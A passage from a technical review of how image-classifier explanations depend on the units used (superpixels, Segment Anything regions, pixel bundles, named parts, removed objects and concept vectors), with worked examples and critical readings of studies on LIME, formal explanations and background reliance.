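where c is the difference in colour, p the distance in pixels, s the spacing between the starting centres, and m a setting called compactness. Suppose the centres are 32 pixels apart and a pixel lies between two of them. One is 8 pixels away with a colour difference of 20, and the other is 24 pixels away with a colour difference of 2. With m = 10, the distances are 20.2 and 7.8, so the pixel joins the farther centre, which matches its colour. With m = 40, they are 22.4 and 30.1, and it joins the nearer one. A high compactness therefore gives tidy, almost square regions, while a low one gives regions that follow edges in colour.

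Quickshift also uses colour and position, but the user does not choose the number of regions. It estimates how many similar pixels surround each pixel, then links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher count. It then cuts every link longer than a set maximum, and the pixels that are still linked form the regions. A smooth sky may form a few large regions, while a page of print may form hundreds of small ones.

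Segment Anything can outline whatever lies at a given point of an image. To cover a whole image, a program can query the model at each point of a grid, such as 32 by 32. The outlines overlap, because the husky, its head and its collar may each get one. According to *ShapBPT* (2026), the raw outlines neither divide the image into separate pieces nor form a nested tree, so some explanation methods cannot use them directly. One remedy is to assign each pixel to the smallest outline that contains it.

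*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) presents a different remedy in DSEG-LIME, a version of LIME. DSEG-LIME discards outlines smaller than 500 pixels and, of the rest, keeps only those that don't lie inside a larger one. It then adds any leftover pixels to the nearest region. The husky's head and collar therefore belong to a single husky region, although the program can be set to split the most important regions into parts and score those as well.

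All these regions show where evidence lies but reveal little about its structure. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) instead uses nested shapes as units and describes each by its size, geometry and whether it raises or lowers the score. The method can therefore summarise which kinds of shape matter for a whole class, as well as show where they lie in one picture.

### How LIME scores regions

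LIME turns any of these divisions into an attribution map:

1. Divide the image into d regions.
2. Draw random masks, usually with an even chance that each region stays visible.
3. Replace the hidden regions with a fixed colour, run the classifier on each edited image, and record its confidence in the class.
4. Give each edited image a weight, which is higher if it resembles the original. A common choice is exp(−h/σ²), where h is the number of hidden regions and σ controls how fast the weight falls.
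5. Find the constant b and the scores w₁ to w_d for which b + w₁z₁ + … + w_dz_d comes closest to the recorded confidences. Here zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. "Closest" means the smallest weighted sum of squared errors.

We can work this out by hand for the earlier classifier with three regions, which outputs "dog" if C is visible or if A and B both are. Suppose its confidence is always 1 or 0, and give all eight masks equal weight. The best fit has b = 0 and scores of 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.75 for C. This correctly ranks C first. But when only A and B are visible, the fitted sum is 0.5, while the true confidence is 1. Adding up separate scores cannot capture the fact that A and B work only together.

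R², a standard measure of fit, is the share of the variation in confidence that the sum reproduces. It is 0.73 in this example. A low R² means the scores describe the classifier poorly, even if they are the same every time.

LIME is meant to describe the classifier's behaviour close to the original image, but most of its edited images are far from it. With 50 regions and an even chance of hiding each, only about 3 masks in a million hide fewer than 10. The weights in step 4 favour mild edits but cannot make up for how few there are. LIME's scores therefore mostly describe the classifier's behaviour when about half the image is hidden, and missingness bias can be severe when that much is hidden.

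### A test on scanned documents

Telnoff and colleagues tested how much the choice of regions matters when everything else in LIME stays the same. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, which contains 400,000 greyscale document scans in 16 categories of equal size. They used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused. To hide a region, they made it black.

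They compared Quickshift and SLIC with a 4 by 4 grid and with boxes that a text-recognition program drew around the printed text. They also combined the text boxes with grids that filled the space between them. To measure consistency, they ran LIME repeatedly on the same page with new random masks and calculated the rank correlation between the results. The correlation is 1 when two runs rank the regions identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

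| Regions | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
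| Text boxes and 4 by 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and 10 by 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Text boxes and 20 by 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes and 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

(The paper's discussion misquotes some of the deletion scores, so the figures here follow its results table.)

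The 4 by 4 grid was the most consistent, although its squares have nothing to do with what is on the page. Consistency between runs measures only how much the ranking depends on which masks LIME drew, not whether the units are meaningful, and 16 regions are easy to rank. If we cut every page into a top and a bottom half, LIME would probably rank the halves the same way nearly every time, but we would learn very little.

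A rough calculation shows why consistency falls as the regions become smaller. With N masks, the random error in each score is proportional to 1/√N. If d regions share the evidence about equally, each region's score is proportional to 1/d. Doubling the number of regions halves the scores, so LIME needs about four times as many masks to rank them as reliably. Telnoff and colleagues found that divisions with more regions did need more masks before the rankings became stable.

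Deletion scores can also mislead. Quickshift had a better deletion score than the grid (0.073 against 0.126) but a far worse insertion score (0.080 against 0.589). If hidden areas are black in both tests, a random ranking has the same insertion and deletion scores on average, because restoring a random half of the regions gives the same kind of image as hiding a random half. Quickshift's two scores differ by only 0.007, so by this measure LIME's ranking was hardly better than a random one. Quickshift's deletion score was probably low because black fragments scattered over a page lower the network's confidence whatever they cover.

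The text boxes have the best insertion and deletion scores, but the comparison may favour them. They do not cover the whole page, and adding the rest of the page as one more region lowered the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179. This suggests that the background stayed visible when the text boxes were the only regions. If so, the images given to the network contained much less black in those tests than in the others.

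### The identification codes

Better evidence for text boxes comes from the identification codes that reveal the category of many RVL-CDIP pages. Earlier work found that classifiers lose a lot of accuracy without these codes. Telnoff and colleagues checked where LIME ranked the code in 60 documents. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, and in one it was 71st.

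Anyone who looked only at the top few SLIC regions would have missed the code on those 10 pages. But Telnoff and colleagues started from the documents where text boxes had ranked the code first. They do not report whether SLIC ever ranked it first when text boxes did not, so we cannot tell from this how often each method finds a code.

They explain the low ranks by saying that SLIC merges the small code with the background around it, which dilutes its importance. This cannot be the whole explanation, because hiding a region that contains the entire code and some blank paper should lower the network's confidence as much as hiding the code alone. Merging does make it harder for the reader to see that the code was responsible. The code's rank is more likely to drop if SLIC splits it between several regions, because the network may still recognise it when one piece is hidden. The larger number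 of SLIC regions also adds random error to every score.

### Which design choices matter on photographs

In photographs, unlike in documents, colour edges often follow the edges of objects. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared a 7 by 7 grid with SLIC regions grown from 49 centres, so both methods gave about the same number of regions. They explained the predictions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on one ImageNet photograph from each of 1,000 classes.

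They also varied how LIME-like methods draw masks, how many masks they use, and how they calculate scores from the results. Testing more than 300 combinations took nearly a billion runs of the networks. Their measure of quality was the insertion score minus the deletion score, in percentage points. The table gives averages over the different ways of drawing masks and over the three networks:

| Regions | What gets its own score | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
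|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Each region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid | Each pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | Each region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | Each pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

PDA scores a region by how much confidence drops on average when the region is hidden, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. To give each pixel its own score, Pihlgren and Främling made the masks fade out near the edges of a region. A pixel's score was then a blend of the scores of nearby regions, weighted by how strongly each region's mask affected that pixel.

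Switching from the grid to SLIC raised region-level results by 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the four scoring methods differed by only about 1 point. With pixel-level scores, SLIC raised results by 1.0 to 1.6 points, roughly the same as the difference between scoring methods. Region-level scores therefore give the clearest support for the claim in the paper's title that segmentation matters more than the choice of method.

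The number of masks mattered more than either. With random masks, LIME's average rose from 6.8 points with 50 masks to 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with several thousand. RISE scored 16.0 points with 50 masks. With that many masks, LIME can fit every measurement exactly, including the noise, because it has 50 unknowns (49 regions and a constant). RISE does not have this problem because it only takes averages.

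SLIC beat a grid on photographs but lost to one on documents. Either the kind of image or the number of regions may explain this. The document grid had 16 squares, while SLIC must have made at least 71 regions on one page, since the code ranked 71st there. Pihlgren and Främling's test is better for comparing the shapes of regions because it kept their number about equal. They acknowledge that it did not measure whether people find the resulting maps useful.

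### Regions from Segment Anything

Knab and colleagues tested whether regions that follow objects improve LIME. They chose 100 images, three of them computer-generated, and explained the predictions of the network EfficientNetB4 using 256 masks per image. They compared Segment Anything with four older algorithms: SLIC, Quickshift, Felzenszwalb (which merges similar neighbouring pixels) and Watershed (which grows regions from starting points until they meet at edges). They adjusted the older algorithms to make about as many regions as Segment Anything, which made an average of 21 per image.

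Each explanation consisted of up to three high-scoring regions. Knab and colleagues counted how often the network kept its class when it saw only those regions, and how often it changed its class when they were hidden. These are tests of sufficiency and necessity. The results for standard LIME were:

| Regions | Class kept, of 100 | Class changed, of 100 | Explanation size | Average user rating, 1 to 5 |
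|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 77 | 72 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 74 | 39 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 68 | 33 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 71 | 43 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 79 | 44 | 0.12 | 2.59 |

Using Segment Anything to define the regions had little effect on sufficiency but a large effect on necessity. We would expect this when photographs contain repeated evidence, because removing a whole object removes more of that evidence at once.

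A result from Knab and colleagues supports this interpretation. When they split the most important objects into parts, hiding the explanation changed the class for 45 images instead of 72, although the explanations were almost as large (0.16 against 0.17). The number of images that kept their class also fell, from 77 to 63.

The advantage of Segment Anything over SLIC depends on the network. On ConvNext, a newer convolutional network, hiding the explanation changed the predicted class for 67 images with Segment Anything and 64 with SLIC. Removing regions one at a time also gave mixed results. On EfficientNetB4, Segment Anything did worse than SLIC in standard LIME (1.12 against 0.81, where lower is better), but better in three variants of LIME that draw or weight the masks differently.

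The user ratings come from 87 people who each judged explanations of 20 images. They gave Segment Anything the top rating in 1,042 of 1,740 cases, or 60%. But they rated how well the highlighted regions explained the predicted class, which favours a neat outline of the object. The study did not test whether the explanations helped participants predict what the network would do or notice its mistakes. Knab and colleagues warn that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the network works.

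Segment Anything can also fail to find any useful regions. For a photograph of a hermit crab against sand of a similar colour, it treated the entire image as one region, so LIME had nothing to compare. SLIC still divided the picture, so LIME could produce an explanation. Discarding outlines smaller than 500 pixels would make a small code or logo part of a neighbouring region, even if Segment Anything had outlined it correctly. Explanations using Segment Anything's better regions also took longer to produce, about 28 seconds compared with 16 for SLIC.

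### Bundling pixels to make proofs feasible

LIME estimates scores from a sample of masks. An abductive explanation, by contrast, guarantees that the class stays the same whatever values the remaining pixels take. To establish this, researchers use a verifier, a program that either proves that no such change exists or finds one. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, build on the following procedure:

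1. Fix every pixel at its original value, and use LIME to rank the pixels from least to most important.
2. Ask the verifier whether the class could change if the next pixel, and all the pixels already released, took any values at all.
3. If it could not, release the pixel. If it could, keep the pixel in the explanation.
4. Continue until every pixel has had its turn.

Explaining a 28 by 28 image pixel by pixel may take 784 queries, one for each pixel. Each query can take exponential time in the worst case, and queries get harder as more pixels are free to vary. Bassan and Katz shorten the procedure by testing several pixels together and using small contrastive explanations to identify pixels that must stay. Most searches on handwritten digits still ran out of time.

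They therefore group the pixels into regions called bundles, and the procedure keeps or releases each bundle as a whole. With 30 bundles, it needs at most 30 questions. The pixels in the kept bundles are still sufficient in the strict logical sense, because every pixel in a released bundle may take any value independently of the others. But as with other regions, the kept bundles can contain pixels that the proof does not need.

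Bassan and Katz used Quickshift to make the bundles. They tested small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. For each collection they chose the 100 images on which the network was least certain, and allowed one hour per image:

| Images and units | Finished within an hour | Average time | Largest possible excess over the smallest explanation |
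|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pixels | 16% | 3,264.5 s | 1.61 times |
| Digits, bundles | 100% | 115.3 s | 5.13 times |
| Clothing, pixels | 100% | 140.8 s | 1.23 times |
| Clothing, bundles | 100% | 119.6 s | 1.62 times |

Most of the digits could be explained only with bundling, but for clothing it saved only about 15% of the time. The last column gives the number of pixels in the explanation divided by a proven lower limit on the size of the smallest possible explanation. On the digits, the bundled explanations could be up to 5.13 times as large as necessary. The real excess may be smaller, because the limit calculated from bundles is cruder than the one calculated from single pixels. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, similarly write that bundles make formal explanations larger but easier to interpret.

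Faster verification is an alternative to bundling. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) addresses the problem of verifiers running out of time. When this happens, the usual procedure keeps the pixel in the explanation because it has no proof that the pixel can vary. For one digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the resulting explanation covered much of the image, and there was no way to tell which pixels mattered and which were kept only because the verifier timed out.

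Their method separates the pixels into those that can provably vary without changing the class, those for which the verifier found a change of class, and those it could not resolve. It also reuses work from earlier questions to the verifier, and it can use single pixels as units in far larger networks than Bassan and Katz used. The pixels with a known change of class covered only a small part of that digit and pointed to a recognisable way of turning it into another. However, the guarantee covers only changes up to a set size in each pixel (0.25 in this example), and hiding a region completely can change its pixels by much more.

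### Choosing the size of the regions

The best region size depends on the smallest cue the explanation has to reveal. If a 224 by 224 image is divided into 50 regions, they average about 1,000 pixels each, so a printed code of 30 by 10 pixels would fill less than a third of one. If the classifier could plausibly be using such codes as a shortcut, they should have their own regions, even if the rest of the image is divided coarsely. For photographs where the main question is which object mattered, 20 regions may be plenty.

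A practical way to settle the size is to start coarse and refine:

1. Draw regions at the largest size that could still separate the cues of interest.
2. Run LIME about ten times with different random masks. If the rankings disagree, use more masks.
3. Split the highest-scoring regions and score the new pieces. Stop when the rankings become unstable and more masks are too expensive.
4. Repeat the process with a different way of drawing regions, and be cautious about any finding that disappears.

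Refining only part of the image keeps the number of regions manageable. If we start with 16 squares and split only the two highest-scoring ones into 16 pieces each, we have 46 regions instead of the 256 we would get by splitting them all. But we never look inside the squares that scored low, and some of them may matter. For example, two copies of the same code in different squares could make both squares look unimportant, because hiding one leaves the other visible. Chockler and colleagues' ReX repeats the search from different random divisions, so its results depend less on any one of them.

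We can also score pixels and then choose regions. The superpixel version of the method in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* keeps a superpixel if a large enough share of its pixels score above a cut-off. But this rule can drop a cue that fills too little of its superpixel.

A region is too coarse if it has a high score and contains several things that might each be responsible, such as a code and a letterhead. Splitting it will show which one matters. If one small piece keeps nearly the whole score, the original region's score came mostly from a small cue. Two cues with opposite effects are harder to notice, because together they can give a region a score close to zero.

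Regions are probably too fine if their rankings change from run to run, or if the insertion score is barely higher than the deletion score. Using more masks will stabilise a ranking that varies by chance, but it will not help if neighbouring regions repeat the same evidence. It is better to merge those regions.

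## Using objects and named parts as units

Suppose we use LIME to explain a classifier's predictions for two photographs of bee-eaters, and the top-scoring region is number 37 in one and number 12 in the other. We can look at each photograph to see what the region shows, but we cannot combine the results, because the numbers only reflect the order in which an algorithm drew the regions. If both regions are named "beak", we can count how often the classifier relies on the beak, compare two networks, and predict what will happen when a bird's beak is out of view. But a person or another model must first decide what the parts are and find them in every image.

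### From superpixels to rules about a class

In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Kunal Rathore and Prasad Tadepalli copy part names from hand-labelled images to unlabelled ones, then use the names to summarise how a classifier recognises a whole class:

1. Outline and name the parts in some images of each class. For birds, the names are head, beak, eye, wings, chest, tail, foot and background.
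2. Cut each new image into SLIC superpixels, and find the labelled image that looks most like it.
3. Match the centre of each superpixel to a point in the labelled image, and copy the part name from that point.
4. Search for minimal sets of superpixels that keep at least 90% of the original confidence when the rest of the image is blurred.
5. Replace the superpixels in each set with their part names, so that a set might become {head, wing}.
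6. Choose a short list of these named sets that together cover the images of the class.

Step 3 matches points by comparing the values that several layers of a network compute at each one. It also favours matches that imply a similar shift in the bird's position. If most points on the bird lie 20 pixels further left in the labelled image, a match 100 pixels to the right gets a low score even if the two points look alike. The matching works well only for similar pictures, so step 2 looks for a bird seen from the same angle.

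Step 4 uses the beam search from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020), which builds several sets at once rather than one, as a greedy search does. In their widest search, Shitole and colleagues cut the image into 49 squares and start with 15 sets of one square each, using the squares that an attribution map ranks highest. They extend every set in 15 ways by adding one more high-ranking square, run the classifier on all 225 results, and keep the best 15. They repeat this until the classifier's confidence on the sets reaches 90% of its confidence on the full image. Rathore and Tadepalli use superpixels instead of squares.

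Step 6 picks rules greedily. Suppose there are ten photographs of bee-eaters, and {head, beak} is sufficient in photographs 1 to 6, {head, wing} in 5 to 9, and {chest, tail} in 9 and 10. The program picks {head, beak} first because it covers the most photographs, then {head, wing} because it adds three more, then {chest, tail} to cover the last. Rathore and Tadepalli count each photograph towards the first rule that covers it. The rules would therefore get shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, even though {head, wing} is sufficient in half of the photographs.

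Rathore and Tadepalli tested the copied names on PartImageNet, a collection of about 24,000 ImageNet pictures in 158 classes with every part already outlined. On average, 84.28% of the superpixels got the right name, with 95% for sports cars and 84% for walker hounds. If errors were independent, all the names in a set of three superpixels would be right only about 60% of the time. The method also needs a fair amount of labelling. They labelled 15% of the images in each class of their bird and car collections, or roughly 1,800 birds and 2,400 cars, and used PartImageNet's existing labels for ImageNet.

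They learned the rules from 70% of the images in each class and measured how many of the other 30% the rules covered. They also tried rules about position, such as "head above body". These covered more of the bird and car images than the part rules did, but not more of the ImageNet images. The higher coverage is less impressive than it looks, because the position rules also count images where the parts they name were not enough on their own. In their illustration, {head, body} covers 19% of images and "head above body" covers 54%, because the second rule includes images whose minimal set was {head, body, tail}.

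Part names also leave out detail. "Head" can mean a superpixel on the eye stripe in one photograph and one on the crown in another. Rathore and Tadepalli point out that the same rule may hold for several classes, so {head, wing} could be the rule for both bee-eaters and albatrosses. The list of parts shows where the classifier found enough evidence, but not what that evidence looked like or whether it was necessary.

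### How many minimal sets one image has

Rathore and Tadepalli show a bee-eater photograph with three different minimal sets for ResNet50. How common this is depends on the search method and on how much confidence a set has to keep. Chockler et al. compared the beam search with their own program, MultEX, which shows the classifier only a small circle of the image, enlarges or moves the circle until the original label returns, and then trims away the pixels it does not need. The table counts only sets that do not overlap:

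| Search and network | Confidence required | ImageNet images with two or more sets |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, VGG (Shitole and colleagues) | 90% of original | 18% |
| Beam search, ResNet50 (Chockler et al.) | 90% of original | 30% |
| MultEX, ResNet50 (Chockler et al.) | 90% of original | 48% |
| MultEX, ResNet50 (Chockler et al.) | None, if the label is the same | 92% |

MultEX found an average of 1.7 sets per image with the 90% requirement and about 3.4 without it. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87, or 4.51 if two sets may share one square. Those averages don't match their own breakdown, in which 79% of images have just one non-overlapping set, which gives an average of about 1.2. The breakdown still supports their main point, that a single heatmap can leave out other evidence that would have been enough, but they found only one separate set for most images at this level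 of confidence.

When several separate sets of parts are each sufficient for the classification, removing one may change nothing, as with the repeated pixels of fur. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images in which removing a sufficient patch does not lower the classifier's confidence.

### Taking a whole object out of the picture

If we hide a few pixels of a boat, the picture still shows a boat, and a good classifier should keep its label. But "ship" is no longer correct once we remove the whole boat and fill the gap with water. We can then call an object necessary if the classifier would not have given the same scene that label without it. If the classifier still answers "ship" after the boat is removed, it is making a mistake, and the rest of the scene is the first place to look for the cause.

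Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a boat on a lake "ship". We make three edited versions, using water to replace the boat and grass to replace the water:

| Picture | Score for "ship" | Winning class |
|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 0.92 | Ship |
| Boat on grass | 0.70 | Ship |
| Water without the boat | 0.35 | Ship |
| Grass without the boat | 0.01 | Another class |

The boat and the water are each sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the label stays the same when either one is removed. The only minimal necessary set is the boat and the water together. Under the averaged definition, the boat is also not necessary for any tolerance below 0.34, because the water alone keeps the score 0.34 above the baseline of 0.01.

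The water can produce the label on its own in the yes-or-no test, but the boat contributes more to the score. Removing the boat lowers the score by 0.57, while removing the water lowers it by only 0.22. The Shapley values, which average what each unit adds to the grass alone and what it adds when the other unit is present, are 0.63 for the boat and 0.28 for the water.

Real classifiers make this kind of mistake. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) removed the labelled objects from ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps, and ran the network ConvNext-Base on the results. The classes it still recognised most often included gondola, canoe, volleyball, bobsled and snorkel.

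The classifier may give empty water a score of 0.35 for "ship" simply because it has to choose from a fixed list and "ship" is the closest class it has for a lake. We can check this with photographs of similar lakes that never had a boat on them. If they score much lower, the edit probably left something behind, such as the boat's wake or reflection. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) addresses this problem in street scenes with a program that also erases shadows, reflections and glare. It excludes scenes where traces remain, such as the red glow of a tail light after the car has been removed.

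The filling can also vary by chance. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), a study of programs that identify individual jaguars, therefore fills each gap using three different random seeds before measuring how much the background reveals about a jaguar's identity.

Named parts are harder to remove than whole objects. In a photograph of a bird, for example, no way of filling in the beak's pixels produces a plausible bird without a beak. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this problem by using computer-drawn birds. Its 50 invented species differ in their beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings, and the program can leave out any of these parts exactly. The training images include birds with missing parts, so such images are not unusual for the network. This gives a clean test of an explanation method, but not of a network trained only on whole birds.

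#### Removing seals from drone photographs

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, tested a network that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They started with 44 images in which the network had detected seals with a confidence of at least 0.40. When they replaced the seals with ice or water, the network found no seals in 36 of the images (82%). When they kept the seals and replaced the background, using 15 new backgrounds for each image, the network missed the seals in 42 of 660 images (6.4%).

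In most of these images, then, the seals were necessary and the original background was not. The paper gives the average confidence for the remaining eight as 0.108, which is below the cut-off for counting a detection. This figure is probably the average over all 44 images, with those without a detection counted as zero, in which case the eight average about 0.59. That is not far below the original 0.696, so either the filling left something seal-like or the network was responding to something else in the scene.

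Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also tried to turn the seals into boats. The generator produced a plausible boat in 20 images, and the network still detected a seal in 10 of them. Replacing the seals with ice or water showed that detection depended on something being at the seal's location, but it could not have revealed that a boat was often enough. The background mattered more in some scenes than in others. The network missed seals in 32% of the beach pictures and in almost none of the office or city pictures.

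### How much classifiers rely on the surroundings

The background may have mattered so little because a detector has to locate the seal. A classifier only has to label the image, so it can make more use of the background.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, separated objects from backgrounds in ImageNet photographs and tested 35 networks. When the networks were given only the object, on a black, white or noise background, accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. When six representative networks were given only the background, with the gap filled in, they still identified the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, roughly nine times as many as expected by chance.

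They then pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most closely related ones. The gap remained after they controlled for the object's size and position and for visible edges, so clumsy pasting is unlikely to be the whole cause.

The size of the object makes a large difference. Fatima and colleagues pasted objects at three sizes into the centre of filled backgrounds. These are the accuracies for ConvNext-Base, which scored 86% on the original photographs:

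| Share of image in the pasted box | Object's own background | Random background | Misleading background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 8.2% |
| 14% | 74.4% | 50.8% | 27.0% |
| 25% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.4% |

The misleading backgrounds came from classes such as gondola and canoe, which the network often recognises without the object. That column uses only ten kinds of object, mostly dogs, but the network classified those objects on their own backgrounds about as accurately (57% to 83%) as it did the full set. A boat may therefore be enough for the network to predict "ship" on any background when it fills the frame, but may not be when it is near the horizon.

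Reliance also depends on which object meets which background. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted the same objects onto different backgrounds and onto plain grey. The classifiers had to choose among eight kinds of animal and vehicle. The table shows how accuracy changed from grey, in percentage points, averaged over 20 classifiers:

| Object | Clouds | Sea | Grass | Building |
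|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −4.2 | −36.5 | −44.1 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −1.3 | −21.4 | −18.9 | −6.5 |
| Cat | −8.0 | −23.7 | −23.9 | −13.5 |
| Dog | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −2.1 |

An airplane that is sufficient on a grey background is often not sufficient in front of a building. Dogs were almost unaffected by the change of background, but this may be because Li counted any of ImageNet's more than one hundred dog breeds as correct, rather than because of how networks recognize dogs.

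Li also used 20 of 40 classifiers to search for the hardest way to give each kind of object a different background, then tested it on the other 20 with new photographs. Accuracy fell from 50.3% with random pairings to 43.7%, so the classifiers partly shared the same weaknesses. To check that pasting was not responsible, Li pasted each object back into its own photograph and excluded classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Only 14 of the 20 classifiers passed on the new photographs. Anyone removing or moving objects could use the same check.

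Diffusion classifiers are more exposed to the background than conventional classifiers because of how they choose a class. A diffusion classifier prompts an image generator with each class name and picks the name that gives the least error in reconstructing the image. Because it adds up the error over all pixels, a large background can outweigh the object. With the background removed, diffusion classifiers in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reached 81.30% accuracy, lower than on the unaltered images, while a conventional baseline reached 97.14%, about the same as on the unaltered images.

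### Evidence that object units miss or misattribute

Lighting, fog and the general layout of a scene have no outline, so no object unit contains them. Replacing the background changes all of them at once without showing which one mattered. Blurring the background doesn't remove them all, because it preserves the layout. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026), which studies programs that search for pictures of the same object, contrasts blur with randomly shuffling the background's pixels, which destroys the layout but keeps exactly the same colours. Using a plain background instead can make a picture more similar to pictures of other objects on plain backgrounds.

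This affects the part-based rules, because Rathore and Tadepalli blur everything outside a minimal set. Blurred water is still a broad blue area under a horizon. The search might therefore report that a boat's hull is sufficient when it is sufficient only with blurred water around it. Running the search again with the background shuffled or replaced by grass would test this.

Errors in an object's outline can also be mistaken for properties of the classifier. If the outline of a boat misses the tip of the mast, the tip stays in the picture when the boat is removed, and if it includes some water, part of the surroundings is removed too. When Fatima and colleagues replaced rectangular boxes with Segment Anything's outlines, ConvNext-Base's accuracy on the smallest objects with their own backgrounds fell from 59.6% to 46.1%. They attribute the drop to poor outlines of small, thin things such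 as insects, although the boxes also had the advantage of including some of the original surroundings. Bersch and colleagues found that automatic filling often left traces of the object, so they selected the areas by hand and inspected every result.

When two things usually appear together, it is hard to tell which one the classifier relies on by removing only one of them. Chockler et al. show a photograph that ResNet50 labels "racket", in which part of the tennis player's shorts is sufficient for the label. That part alone gets a confidence of 0.25, slightly more than either of two sets that include part of the racket. Removing only the racket or only the shorts might leave the label unchanged, so, as with the boat and the water, we have to test each one alone and both together.

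Finally, the person who chooses the names may leave out what the classifier uses. Rathore and Tadepalli removed relations involving "background", which they did not consider meaningful, from their position rules. Coverage fell, which means that some of the minimal sets included background, but a reader of the finished list would not know this. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) avoid hand-labelling by having one model suggest attributes such as "yellow beak" for each class and another outline them. They keep an attribute only if it appears often enough and its outlines cover the class's object well, which favours parts of a boat over the water around it.

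Even correctly named parts may not match how the network processes an image. In one of their tests, Hesse and colleagues assume that a simplified version of the network treats each part separately, but they acknowledge that the real network may not. The real network might respond to the angle between a beak and a head, which belongs to neither part. Wang and Lu (2026) found in *Inference Dynamics* that the influence of a cue such as a background spreads to other locations as the image passes through a network's layers. In the later layers, replacing the values at the cue's original location no longer undoes its effect on the output. A heatmap from one of those layers could therefore be brightest over the boat even though some of the influence it shows there came from the water.

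## Using named concepts as units, by erasing them from the representation

A concept such as "foggy" can be a unit of explanation even though fog has no outline. If a network responds to fog, its internal representation should differ between foggy and clear pictures, so a program can edit the representation to erase that difference and check whether the predicted class changes.

### Concept vectors from labelled pictures

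Each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. If pictures of striped things lie further in some direction than other pictures, that direction is a concept vector for "striped". The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that such directions exist for most human ideas.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, find the direction from examples. They collect pictures of striped things (in some experiments only 30, from a search engine) and a set of random pictures, then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from one layer's numbers. The concept vector is the arrow at right angles to the flat boundary this classifier learns. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) lists two kinds of linear classifier for finding the arrow,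 and a simpler method, subtracting the random pictures' average from the striped pictures' average. If the striped pictures average (3, 1) and the random ones (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0). Elisha and colleagues use subtraction because it is less sensitive to small disturbances than a trained classifier.

The vector captures whatever separates the two sets, which may not be what the user had in mind. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. If a watermark appears mostly on pictures of horses, a vector for "watermark" will partly point towards horses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that both sets therefore usually need to come from the same class.

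### Why sensitivity is not enough

Kim and colleagues use the vectors in a method called TCAV. For each picture of a class, they calculate how fast the class score would rise if the representation moved slightly along the concept vector. The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which this slope is positive. To exclude meaningless vectors, they repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and test whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. By this measure, "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras.

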